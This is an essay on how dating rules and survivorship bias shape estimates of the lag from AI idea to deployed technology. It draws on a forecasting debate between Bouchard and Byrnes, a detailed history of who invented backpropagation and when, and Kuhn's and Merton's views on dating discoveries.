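# How dating choices and survivorship bias affect estimates of the lag from AI idea to deployed technology

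## What is a lag estimate, and how is it used to forecast AI?

A lag estimate measures how long an idea took to become working technology. Someone picks the year the idea began and the year the technology arrived, then subtracts the first from the second. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) use these estimates to predict what comes next. They reason that if earlier AI ideas took decades to mature, the idea behind human-level AI will too, so human-level AI is a long way off.

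Choosing the two dates is harder than subtracting them. An idea rarely has a single start date, and technology tends to arrive in stages, so two careful people can study the same history and get estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

### Terms

The *lag* is the number of years between an idea's origin date and its endpoint, when it counts as mature, deployed technology. The *origin date* is the year someone chooses as the start of the idea, such as the year of its first publication or first working demonstration. The *endpoint* is the event someone chooses as the technology's arrival, such as a record result in a competition, the first commercial use, or the point at which millions of people have it.

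To forecast deployment from a lag, forecasters need both the lag, L, and the number of years until somebody has the idea, D. The wait from today is D + L. If L is 30 and the idea comes five years from now, the wait is 35 years. If the idea was already published 20 years ago, D is −20 and the wait is only 10 years. History provides evidence about L but rather little about D, which can be negative without anyone knowing it.

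AI forecasts usually take artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI as the endpoint, and neither is a clearly defined event. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the common definition of AGI as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds humans at the vast majority of cognitive tasks. It also lists other thresholds, including the ability to do most economically valuable work (from OpenAI's 2018 charter), $100 billion in profits, and 10% growth in world GDP. A system could meet one of these thresholds years before another.

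Transformative AI is AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser explains that most people who encounter this definition imagine a much smaller change than it describes. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. He adds in a footnote that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact by its forecast date, only a decent chance that the impact would be more or less locked in by then. These two endpoints could be decades apart. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found it far from obvious what a change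 "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of.

The history involves a handful of technologies. A *neural network* is a program made of many simple units with adjustable connections between them. It learns from examples through small changes to the strength of those connections, instead of following rules written by a programmer. *Backpropagation* is the standard method for working out how to change each connection, and researchers disagree about who invented it and when. *Deep learning* is the use of neural networks with many layers. The *transformer*, which dates from 2017, is a neural network design in which each piece of the input can draw directly on every other piece. A *large language model* (LLM) is a very large neural network, nearly always a transformer, that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. An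 *expert system* is a different kind of program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules written by people and chains them together to draw conclusions.

### The lag argument in premises

People seldom write the lag argument out in full. With its steps apart it looks like this:

1. AGI needs an idea that nobody has found yet, or one that exists but is not yet mature.
2. Past ideas in AI took decades to go from origin to mature technology.
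3. The next idea will take about as long as the past ones did.
4. So AGI is far off.

Premise 1 is a claim about the technology, not its history, and a fair amount of expert opinion supports it. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches (using the same methods with more computing power and more data) would produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Fortune (2025) reported that result alongside the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that bigger LLMs alone will not reach human level. Fortune (2026) reported that LeCun still held this view in January 2026, that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called current systems "nowhere near" AGI, and that top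 executives at OpenAI and Anthropic took a starkly different position.

The survey is from early 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. Its question also doesn't match what premise 1 requires, because a researcher can doubt that scaling alone will be enough and still think that a modest addition to current methods would be.

Even if premise 1 is true, the conclusion doesn't follow without historical evidence. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander grants the need for a new paradigm (a new basic approach) but disputes that this implies a distant date.

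Premise 2 depends on dates, because every lag in the historical record is the endpoint date minus the origin date. An earlier origin or a later endpoint makes the lag longer. The usual temptation is to *back-date* the origin. Once an idea has succeeded, people look for precursors and nearly always find some. Accepting an earlier precursor as the true origin adds years to the lag, even though the speed of the work hasn't changed.

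**Premise 3 depends on the choice of sample.** It assumes that the ideas on a list are a fair guide to an idea that is not on it. But such lists tend to consist of famous ideas, which are famous because they worked. They leave out the *dead ends*, the ideas that have not become mature technology by the date of the count. This is *survivorship bias*, the error that comes from studying only the cases that succeeded. The next idea might be a dead end, and nobody can tell in advance whether it is.

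Premise 3 also requires past and future lags to be measured from the same starting point. If past lags run from first publication, the next idea's lag must too, and that idea may already have been published.

Even without these problems, extrapolating from the past is risky. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped growth curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72%, a figure he offered as notional. Use in the United States is now about 92% and still rising. Fisher and Severini argue more broadly that the public debate over AI's future is mostly about how technological change works, including which time frame is right for predictions, and much less about the machines. The lag argument fits that description well, because two people can agree on every technical fact about LLMs and still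 disagree about premises 2 and 3.

### The argument in use

Two people did roughly this in October 2025. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a post on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%. Bouchard set a demanding endpoint, a system that thinks, plans and learns as humans do, from no more examples than a human needs. Most of the post is about the weaknesses of LLMs, and the lag argument comes near the end. Bouchard wrote that some paradigm beyond LLMs will eventually appear, but that nobody knows what it is or when it will come. Even if someone found it soon, Bouchard considered it "extremely unlikely" to get from conception to working AGI in seven years.

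Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, replied under Bouchard's post the next day. Byrnes also thinks LLMs will never become AGI, so he did not dispute premise 1, but he objected to the seven-year figure. He asked readers to imagine someone in 2018 making a prediction about an AI paradigm that existed in little more than a paper or two, when the best AI could not pass an eighth-grade science test. The person predicts that within seven years, people will have put hundreds of billions of dollars into the paradigm and written 40,000 papers on it, and its systems will pass PhD qualifying exams in every field. Anyone would have called that extremely unlikely, but it happened. Byrnes concluded that the time from obscurity to AGI could be long or short, and that Bouchard should have much wider error bars.

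Bouchard answered that seven years of LLMs had not produced AGI. Most people who expect AGI soon think it will take another two to seven years. If LLMs do lead to AGI on that schedule, the full lag from the first proof of concept will be 9 to 14 years. If LLMs don't lead to AGI, their history still shows that a lot of progress can happen in seven years, though that may not be enough to reach AGI.

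Byrnes pressed for a reason. He was happy to accept that a new paradigm *might* take longer than seven years; what he wanted was the evidence that it almost certainly would. His own starting point would be something like 50-50. Bouchard conceded that the reason was an intuition from watching AI progress, and added that the speed anyone sees "depends where you start and end and what examples you choose". Start deep learning at the invention of backpropagation in 1970, end it at AlexNet, and the lag is 41 years. (AlexNet is the neural network whose win in an image-recognition contest set off the deep learning boom. Bouchard dates it to 2011; the contest was in 2012, so the gap is really 42.)

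LeCun published a research roadmap in 2022 and said in 2024 that carrying it out would take at least a decade, so his own estimate implies a lag of 12 years or more. Byrnes did not accept 2022 as the start of the lag that matters, which he counted from a research programme's last obscure paper, after which the work is too impressive to ignore. He guessed that this lag would be zero to two years from the first obvious signs of such work. Many programmes spend years or decades in obscurity, and he agreed that the lag from a programme's first obscure paper is much longer than seven years.

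Put side by side, the comparisons look like this:

| Put forward by | Idea | Origin date | Endpoint | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Large language models | 2018, a paper or two | 2025, expert exams passed | 7 |
| Bouchard | Large language models, if they lead to AGI | 2018, proof of concept | AGI, on the dates of those who expect it soon | 9 to 14 |
| Bouchard | LeCun's roadmap | 2022, position paper | Human-level AI, on LeCun's estimate | 12 or more |
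| Bouchard | Deep learning | 1970, backpropagation | AlexNet | 41 |
| Byrnes | The next paradigm | First obviously impressive results | AGI and beyond | 0 to 2 |

The top two rows have the same technology and origin date and differ only in the endpoint, which is exams for Byrnes and AGI for Bouchard. Changing the origin date can affect the estimate just as much. LLMs are neural networks, and Alexander's list of milestones in Astral Codex Ten dates neural networks to the 1950s. Counting from then to Byrnes's endpoint would change his lag from seven years to roughly seventy.

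Bouchard correctly objects that the seven-year case stopped short of AGI, but so did the 41-year case, which ended with AlexNet, a system that recognised objects in photographs. On Bouchard's definition, nobody has built AGI, so any historical lag in this debate has to be measured to a lesser endpoint. If a record result on a hard test counts as the endpoint for deep learning, it should also count for language models.

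Byrnes used his one fast example only to argue against near-certainty. It is decent evidence for that, but it doesn't show how common fast examples are. He also argued that the next paradigm could move faster than LLMs did, since researchers now have far more computing power and better software. A commenter called titotal replied that much of this is probably optimised for the current kind of model and might not carry over, and Byrnes agreed that some of it would not.

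The stated disagreement between Bouchard and Byrnes narrowed. Bouchard pointed out that the 0.1% figure was for AGI by 2032 overall, and that the post had given no figure for getting from conception to AGI. Byrnes said that he would not have bothered to reply to a figure of "under 20%". He also suggested that the right idea might already be ten or more years old, which would make D negative and a long lag compatible with an early arrival. Three weeks later, in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) still put the probability of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000.

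Neither of them cited an idea that failed. Language models and deep learning were cited because they succeeded, and LeCun's roadmap is too recent to judge. In 2018, the paper or two that Byrnes had in mind were among a great many others, most of which nobody now has a reason to remember. So before anyone relies on the number in premise 2, they need to know how it changes when the dates change and when the missing failures are included.

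## When was backpropagation invented?

Bouchard's figure of 41 years for deep learning starts in 1970. That is a defensible date for the invention of backpropagation, but some people argue for 1960, 1974, 1981 or 1986. The two sides of any such argument mostly agree on the facts. They disagree about how much of the method someone had to have written down, and for what purpose, before it counts as backpropagation.

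### How the method works

A network's *weights* are the adjustable strengths of its connections. For example, a network might have one input and two weights in a row. The input is 2 and the first weight is 3, so the middle value is 2 × 3 = 6. The second weight is 4, so the output is 6 × 4 = 24. The right answer, or target, is 20.

Training needs a single number, the *loss*, that measures how wrong the network is. Half the squared error is a common choice. Here the error is 24 − 20 = 4, so the loss is ½ × 4² = 8.

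To bring the loss down, the trainer needs the *gradient* for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Backpropagation finds the gradients by starting at the output and working back:

1. If the output rises by a tiny amount, the loss rises by 4 times that amount. (The rate of change of half the squared error is the error itself.)
2. The output is 6 times the second weight, so the second weight's gradient is 4 × 6 = 24.
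3. The output is also 4 times the middle value, so the loss changes 4 × 4 = 16 times as fast as the middle value does.
4. The middle value is 2 times the first weight, so the first weight's gradient is 16 × 2 = 32.

Both gradients are positive, so both weights should come down. Subtracting a thousandth of each gradient from its weight changes the weights to 2.968 and 3.976, which lowers the output to about 23.60 and the loss to about 6.49. Repeating this moves the output towards 20. These repeated small steps are *gradient descent*, an older and separate idea from backpropagation, which only computes the gradients.

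A cruder way to get them is to change one weight at a time and run the network again. Raising the first weight from 3 to 3.01 increases the loss from 8 to 8.3232, a rise of about 32 times the change in the weight. Putting that weight back and raising the second to 4.01 gives a loss of 8.2418, a rise of about 24 times the change. This method takes an extra run for every weight, so a network with a million weights would need a million and one runs for a single training step.

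Backpropagation gets all million gradients from one forward run and one backward pass, because the weights share most of the arithmetic. The 4 from step 1 goes into both gradients above. In a bigger network, the computer calculates a number like the 16 in step 3 once and uses it for every weight behind that point. In *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, the mathematician Griewank (2012) quotes a 1982 complaint by Phil Wolfe, a specialist in optimisation, that people wrongly believed calculating a function of n variables and its gradient took about n + 1 times as much computation as calculating the function alone. With some care, the ratio is usually 1.5. The backward pass needs values from the forward run, such as the 6 in step 2, so the computer has to store them, which takes memory, or calculate them again.

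The rule for multiplying rates along a chain like this is the *chain rule* of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. Using it does not guarantee an efficient calculation. Suppose a network has ten layers of ten units, and each unit connects to every unit in the next layer. There are ten billion routes from the first layer to the last but only 900 connections. Applying the chain rule to each route separately and adding up the results would give the right gradients, but far more slowly than backpropagation, which visits each connection once.

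In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a deep learning researcher who has written a great deal about who deserves credit in the field, stresses that backpropagation is the efficient way of applying the chain rule to big networks, not just the chain rule itself. If the two were treated as the same, backpropagation would date from 1676 and the lag to AlexNet would be 336 years.

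### Control theory, 1960 to 1962

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system, such as an aircraft, towards a goal at the lowest cost. An engineer can divide a flight into stages, each with its own control setting. To improve the plan, the engineer has to know how changing an early setting would affect the final cost, and that effect passes through all the later stages. The two-weight network poses the same problem, with layers in place of stages and weights in place of settings.

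Henry Kelley published a backward method for such problems in 1960, and Arthur Bryson followed in 1961. Stuart Dreyfus then found a simpler derivation that needs only the chain rule. Schmidhuber dates this derivation to 1962. The Chessprogramming wiki, a reference site for chess programmers, dates it to 1961, when Dreyfus wrote a paper on it for the RAND Corporation.

These papers lacked generality. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, grants that the methods of the 1960s already reused results from one stage to the next. But they passed the derivatives back through full *Jacobian* matrices, tables of how every quantity in one stage responds to every quantity in the stage before. They did not explicitly handle links that skip a stage, or reduce the computation when most entries in the table are zero. Schmidhuber added that these improvements may have seemed obvious to the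 authors, but the same passage in his 2022 history omits this concession. In the two-weight network each table has a single entry, so Kelley's method would compute the same 4, 16 and 32.

More importantly, the control theorists who described the technique in the 1960s were not trying to make anything learn. In 1969, Bryson and Yu-Chi "Larry" Ho published a standard textbook on control, which some people credit with backpropagation. Ho later sat on the Harvard committee of Paul Werbos, who wanted to use the method to train neural networks. Werbos recalled in a 1993 interview that Ho doubted it would work and that the committee told him to prove some theorems first. This is Werbos's side of an old dispute, told two decades later. If it is roughly accurate, an expert on the 1960s technique did not recognise it as a way to train neural networks when Werbos proposed it.

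Neural network researchers of the time were stuck for a different reason. Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first learning networks, wrote about "back-propagating errors" in 1962, so the phrase is older than the method. But his units were either on or off. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves such a unit unchanged, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to adjust the weight. Shun-ichi Amari got further in 1967, when he proposed training networks of many layers by gradient descent and, with a student, trained a five-layer network in which two layers could learn. Schmidhuber regards that as genuine deep learning, but generally less efficient than backpropagation.

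### Linnainmaa, 1970 and 1976

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, wanted to know how much each rounding error in a long calculation would distort the final result. These errors arise because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits at each step. Training a neural network raises the same mathematical question about its weights, namely how much a small change in each one would affect the final result. Griewank reports that the idea for how to calculate this came to Linnainmaa one afternoon in a Copenhagen park in 1970.

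His master's thesis of that year contains the general procedure. It handles any calculation that breaks down into elementary steps, however those steps are linked, and works backward through them once. The notes to *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution* (Schmidhuber, 2021), an essay on a later neural network, cite chapters 6 and 7 of the thesis and computer code on pages 58 to 60. So both the algorithm and a program for it existed by 1970. Mathematicians call the procedure the *reverse mode of automatic differentiation*, and today's standard software for training neural networks is built on it.

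The thesis was written in Finnish and was about numerical accuracy, with no reference to neural networks. Six years later, *Taylor Expansion of the Accumulated Rounding Error* (Linnainmaa, 1976) presented some of its results in English, including how to calculate the influence of each local error on the accumulated error. A neural network researcher would have had no reason to read that paper. Griewank adds that Linnainmaa never promoted the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and that it got little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

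Even this date is less certain than it seems. Griewank credits Ostrowski, a chemical engineering researcher, with discovering and using the same procedure "some five years earlier", and cites a 1971 publication. That citation fits better if the five years are counted back from Linnainmaa's 1976 English paper rather than from his 1970 thesis, which would give 1965.

### Galushkin, 1974

Alexander Galushkin's *Synthesis of Multi-Layer Pattern Recognition Systems* went to the printers in Moscow on 28 February 1974, six months before Werbos's thesis. Among the sources used here, the fullest case for crediting Galushkin with backpropagation is a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Why the backpropagation algorithm became the "ignition button" of the modern AI revolution*. According to the post, Galushkin derived the gradients for networks with any number of hidden layers (the layers between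 input and output), calculated them from the last layer back to the first, and worked through small examples with two and three layers. The book had no large experiments and did not use the word backpropagation. It was published only in Russian, with a print run of 8,000, and had few references to Western work.

If that description is right, Galushkin, unlike Linnainmaa, had a backward calculation of gradients designed for training multi-layer networks. But the post is partisan. It calls for renaming the algorithm "Galushkin's Method", and its only listed source is Galushkin's own book. It also argues that a six-month gap rules out an independent discovery by Werbos. That doesn't follow, and elsewhere the post credits Werbos with an independent discovery.

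The dispute has little effect on the estimated lag, because both works date from 1974. The post also mentions papers from 1972 and 1973 by Galushkin and two colleagues. If the earliest contains the method, the origin is two years earlier.

### Werbos, 1974 and 1981

Unlike Linnainmaa, Werbos came to the problem from machine intelligence. He wanted a system that could learn to act and achieve goals, which needed a component that would learn how the world works. Backpropagation was his method for that component. In a Mind Matters interview, *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021), he said he proposed it to his Harvard committee as a thesis topic in 1972.

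By Werbos's account in the 1993 interview, his committee first doubted the idea and later considered it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. He asked Marvin Minsky, probably the best-known AI researcher of the day, for support. Minsky replied that everybody knew neurons fire in all-or-nothing spikes, so nobody would believe in a network of smooth ones. The political scientist Karl Deutsch finally sponsored the thesis and suggested a practical problem, a model for forecasting nationalism. The usual statistical method was too slow for this model, so Werbos programmed backpropagation instead.

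Werbos's thesis, *Beyond Regression*, dates from August 1974 and calls the method "dynamic feedback". Its subtitle mentions new tools for the behavioural sciences. In the spring of 1975 Werbos lent a copy to Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, who later admitted that it was soon buried under other papers on his desk. Kanal wondered whether a title that mentioned neural networks would have made a difference. Werbos advertised the method in a 1978 article, but page limits kept out the appendix that explained it.

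Werbos presented the method to a wider audience at a conference in New York that ran from 31 August to 4 September 1981. The proceedings came out in 1982, so some histories use 1981 and others 1982. The podcast episode Data Science Decoded's *Data Science #33* (2025) has 1980 in its title. Werbos's paper is mostly about computing derivatives in large models with little computation, with uses in economics and engineering. Schmidhuber considers it the first application of efficient backpropagation to neural networks.

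Schmidhuber and Werbos's supporters disagree about Werbos's 1974 thesis. In 2014 Schmidhuber described it as containing "some preliminary, NN-specific discussion" (NN for neural network) in a single subsection. He implies there, without saying so outright, that the thesis lacked the efficient form of the algorithm, since he gives 1981 as the year of its first use on networks. Others start with the thesis. A University of Washington lecture slide, *History of Neural Networks Research*, credits backpropagation to Werbos in 1974, Parker in 1985, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986, and doesn't mention Linnainmaa.

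Some evidence suggests that the efficient form was already in the thesis. Even the LessWrong post that argues for Galushkin describes the thesis as computing all the derivatives in one backward pass and illustrating this on a two-layer network. Werbos also recalls turning to backpropagation for his nationalism model because the alternative was too slow. A close reading of the thesis by someone who doesn't favour a particular candidate would be better evidence than either account.

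The positions are probably closer than they sound, because the thesis could contain both an efficient general algorithm and a small sketch of its use on networks. In that case, "preliminary" would be a fair description of only the sketch. Dating backpropagation to 1981 instead of 1974 would shorten the lag to AlexNet from 38 years to 31.

### Parker, LeCun and the *Nature* paper, 1985 and 1986

David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version of backpropagation in 1985. Parker had already filed an invention report on his version at Stanford in 1982. LeCun's paper was in French. Neither version reached many people before a more famous paper appeared.

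David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, had worked out backpropagation independently around 1982. He wanted to train networks with more than one layer and started from a known rule for a single layer. When he showed the result to Geoffrey Hinton, Hinton argued that it wouldn't work because the units in a layer would all learn the same thing, and because training would get stuck at a setting that no small change could improve, even though a much better one existed. Hinton preferred a rival method of his own, the Boltzmann machine, and worked on it for more than a year. When he came back to backpropagation, none of his students would program it, so he did it himself over a weekend. The weights in his first test looked wrong, and he nearly dropped the method again before he checked the error and found that it was zero.

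According to interviews that Rumelhart and Hinton gave in the 1990s, the group that made backpropagation famous had it for about three years before writing it up. Rumelhart had slides on it ready for a meeting in 1983 but chose to talk about something else.

The 1986 *Nature* paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, opens by describing "a new learning procedure, back-propagation". The procedure was not new, but the paper added the name that stuck and experiments in which hidden layers learned useful features of the data that nobody had programmed in. Schmidhuber calls this an experimental analysis of a known method, and notes that computing had become about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. He also faults researchers from the 1980s for leaving out their predecessors, even in later surveys.

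Rumelhart said he did not know about Werbos's work and acknowledged that better scholarship might have found the precursors. Hinton does not claim to have invented backpropagation. Synced (2020) reported that, during a public feud with Schmidhuber, Hinton wrote that press reports crediting him with the invention were "completely wrong".

### Priority and paternity

Yuxi Liu, who has written a history of these rediscoveries, distinguishes *priority*, which belongs to whoever had the idea first, from *paternity*, which belongs to the person from whom others learned it. Liu credits Linnainmaa with priority only, Rumelhart with paternity only, and Werbos with both.

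Two later rediscoveries support the verdict on Linnainmaa. Griewank worked on numerical methods, the field of Linnainmaa's thesis, yet he rediscovered the reverse mode on his own in the summer of 1987, 17 years after the thesis. A colleague had challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself. Bernt Speelpenning had also rediscovered the reverse mode in 1980, while trying to generate efficient code automatically.

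Werbos's claim is harder to judge. He was first only if the question is who first developed backpropagation for neural networks, and even then Galushkin has a rival claim. Liu credits Werbos with inventing the method because neural network researchers adopted it after Werbos's paper of the early 1980s. But most of those researchers read Rumelhart's paper, and Rumelhart had not learned the method from Werbos.

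Backpropagation is hard to date partly because it has a different name in each field. Werbos (2006), in *Backwards Differentiation in AD and Neural Nets*, lists the reverse mode, the full adjoint method and backpropagation as names for the same backward calculation. People could therefore reinvent it without knowing, and historians have to search many fields for precursors. Schmidhuber's survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, gives a range of dates in its section heading, "1960-1981 and Beyond".

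### The lags

The estimated lag also depends on which event is chosen as the endpoint. LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train networks that read handwritten digits. NCR built these networks into cheque-reading machines, which American banks began using in 1996. AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012, with an improvement that Schmidhuber puts at 41.4%. ChatGPT brought the technology to the general public in 2022.

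Each combination of dates answers a different question:

| Origin date | Cheque reading, 1996 | AlexNet, 2012 | ChatGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970, Linnainmaa's thesis | **26 years.** How long after someone wrote down the general algorithm did banks rely on it? | **42 years.** How long after someone wrote it down did it win a major image contest? | **52 years.** How long after someone wrote it down did the public have a product that depended on it? |
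| 1974, Werbos's thesis | **22 years.** How long after someone proposed it for learning machines did banks rely on it? | **38 years.** How long after that proposal did it win a major image contest? | **48 years.** How long after that proposal did the public have such a product? |
| 1986, *Nature* paper | **10 years.** How long after the field learned of it did banks rely on it? | **26 years.** How long after the field learned of it did it win a major image contest? | **36 years.** How long after the field learned of it did the public have such a product? |

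The longest lag is more than five times the shortest. Two of the lags are 26 years, one from a Finnish thesis to a bank and the other from a *Nature* paper to a contest, so "26 years for backpropagation" could mean either.

ChatGPT depended on the transformer as well as backpropagation, and the transformer was not invented until 2017. A forecaster who uses the 52 years in the ChatGPT column as the lag for a single idea is therefore also counting the time it took to develop other ideas.

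Computing power accounts for some of the delay in every column. Minsky said in 1991 that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for the method. So if neural network researchers had read Linnainmaa's thesis at once, they might have gained much less than the 16 years between it and the *Nature* paper, though nobody can say how much less.

After 1986 researchers had the method but doubted that it could train networks with many layers unless some other technique prepared the weights first. Schmidhuber's group showed in 2010 that backpropagation alone was enough, using fast graphics chips to break the record on a standard test of handwritten digits. He therefore writes that acceptance took four decades from 1970. In 2011 a network from his group won a traffic-sign contest with an error rate of 0.56%, against 1.16% for humans. Schmidhuber acknowledges that featuring his own team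 so prominently in his history may look like a conflict of interest. But ending the lag in 2010 or 2011 instead of 2012 changes it by only a year or two, far less than the choice between ending it at a contest win and ending it at a bank's use of the technology.

Byrnes counted his seven years for language models from a paper or two that other researchers soon read and built on. The closest equivalent for backpropagation is 1986, and counting from then, deep learning took 26 years, still far longer than language models. Bouchard's count also includes the 16 years from 1970 to 1986, when the algorithm existed but few neural network researchers had heard of it.

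## What should count as the birth of an idea?

The 42-year and 26-year lags from backpropagation to AlexNet are measured from different kinds of event. A forecast that uses either one has to measure the next idea's lag from the same kind of event.

### Four dating rules

Nearly every origin date in a history like this follows one of four rules.

The *first statement of the mathematics* is when someone first writes the method down fully enough for a reader to carry it out. This date suits a forecaster who has a brand-new paper and wants to know how long it will take, if the idea is right, for working technology to depend on it. The lag from this date includes the years when hardly anyone reads the paper.

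The *first use for the purpose* rule dates an idea from when someone first proposed the method for the job that later made it famous. Under this rule, backpropagation dates from about 1974 rather than from Linnainmaa's earlier work, which was about rounding errors. The rule suits a forecaster who wants to know how long techniques take to reach deployment after AI researchers borrow them from another field.

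Dating an idea from its *first working demonstration* suits someone who has just seen a prototype. But "working" is ambiguous, since it describes both the network that Hinton programmed over a weekend and the cheque readers that banks installed more than a decade later. Anyone who uses this rule has to specify how hard a task the demonstration must perform.

The *first wide uptake* is when many separate groups use the method. It suits someone watching a field that has already switched to a new approach, and it is close to what Byrnes meant by starting his count at a programme's last obscure paper. Uptake is gradual, so this rule also needs a threshold, such as the hundredth paper by outsiders. Still, of the four events, it is the easiest to recognise as it happens.

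Measuring a lag from one kind of starting date and applying it from another causes errors. Suppose researchers published a method in 2021, laboratories everywhere adopted it in 2026, and a forecaster's only precedent is deep learning. Deep learning's lag was 26 years from wide uptake, so counting from uptake gives a wait of 26 years. Its lag was 42 years from first statement, and five years have passed since the new method was published, so counting from first statement gives a wait of 37 years. The count from uptake is the better guide because backpropagation spent 16 years in obscurity and the new method spent only five. The worst choice is to start the 42 years in 2026, because that adds 16 years of obscurity for a method that is already widely used.

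The count should start from the latest stage that the new idea has clearly reached. This may discard useful information, since an idea that was slow to catch on might also be slow afterwards. Backpropagation was slow at both stages and language models were fast at both, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

### Kuhn on discoveries without a date

All four rules assume that there was an event that can be dated. In 1962, Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, disputed this for many discoveries, both in the *Science* article "The Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery" and in "Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries," a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. His main example was the discovery of oxygen.

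At least three people have a claim to the discovery of oxygen. Carl Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, was the first of them to prepare a fairly pure sample, but he published only after others had announced the gas. In 1774 the British scientist Joseph Priestley collected the gas given off by heated red oxide of mercury and took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew. In 1775 he decided it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance that chemists then believed burning things gave off. In Paris, Antoine Lavoisier reported early in 1775 that the gas was "air itself entire", only purer. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a separate substance and one of the two main components of the atmosphere, a conclusion Priestley never accepted.

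It's hard to say who discovered oxygen, or when. If having an impure sample is enough, everyone who bottled air discovered it. If the discoverer has to know what the gas is, Priestley doesn't qualify, and Lavoisier qualifies in 1777 at the earliest. Even then, Lavoisier thought oxygen was a "principle of acidity" that became a gas by combining with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists kept the principle of acidity until after 1810 and caloric until the 1860s, by which time oxygen had long been a standard substance.

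Kuhn concluded that oxygen had not been discovered before 1774 and had been by 1777 or shortly afterwards, and that any exact date in between is arbitrary. Discovering a new sort of thing means recognising both that it exists and what it is, and working out what it is takes time. He made the same point about X-rays, which emerged in Würzburg between 8 November and 28 December 1895. At least one other investigator had already seen the glow that prompted Wilhelm Röntgen's investigation, but had not discovered anything from it.

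Some discoveries are easier to date. *Scientific Discovery*, a later philosophical paper on Kuhn's argument, distinguishes cases like oxygen from those in which scientists had the right concept before they observed the thing. A chemist who looks for a new element to fill a known gap in the periodic table knows what it is when they find it, so the discovery usually has a date.

Backpropagation fits neither pattern well. Linnainmaa knew what he had written down, and his thesis has a date, but people took years to see what the method could be used for. Kuhn's argument still applies if "what it is" includes "what it can do", in which case the discovery of backpropagation ran from about 1970 to 1986.

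But Kuhn's own examples can be dated to within three years in one case and seven weeks in the other, and uncertainty of that size would hardly affect a lag of several decades. His argument is a good reason to give origin dates as ranges, though it doesn't explain why the ranges for AI ideas are so wide. His treatment of Scheele helps more with that question. Kuhn excluded Scheele because unpublished work had no effect on what happened next. This is a choice of dating rule, and a strict version would also exclude Linnainmaa, whose thesis was available but changed nothing in neural network research.

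### Merton on multiple discovery and loose resemblance

Ideas often have more than one birth. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, discussed their explanation that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are looking at the problem. He found that many people had reached this explanation independently, including Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein, and that Francis Bacon had set down some of its main ingredients about 350 years before Merton's paper.

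Merton argued that a discovery has to be noticed, as well as made, to become part of science. Often someone publishes a new idea, nobody notices, and it has no effect until another person finds it again. Several independent discoveries give an idea several chances to be noticed, so Merton rejected the inference people sometimes make that all but one of the discoverers were superfluous. On this view, the reinventions of backpropagation helped the method reach the field, and the earliest inventor may have contributed least to that.

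He also noted that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Discoveries are therefore "inevitable" only under conditions that nobody has specified, and a list of 150 successes isn't enough to identify them.

A discovery repeats an earlier one only if the two ideas are the same. Merton distinguished three degrees of resemblance in the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*. In a true *rediscovery*, the earlier and later versions are identical or serve the same function. In an *anticipation*, the earlier version overlaps with the later one, but its author did not draw the same consequences. An *adumbration* only vaguely foreshadows the later idea, with almost none of the consequences worked out. Merton called the determined search for such foreshadowings *adumbrationism*. At its worst, people doing this treat a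 faint likeness as an identity and read into an old text what only later readers could have found there.

The grades give a practical test of whether a competent reader at the time could have implemented the method from the text. Linnainmaa's thesis passes because it contains the procedure and a program. Leibniz's chain rule of 1676 fails because a reader would still have had to invent the efficient order of calculation. People still argue about Kelley's method of 1960 because it falls between these two cases.

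### Why searching makes lags longer

Under the first-statement rule, an idea's origin date is the date of the earliest acceptable version anyone has found. Finding another version can make that date earlier but not later.

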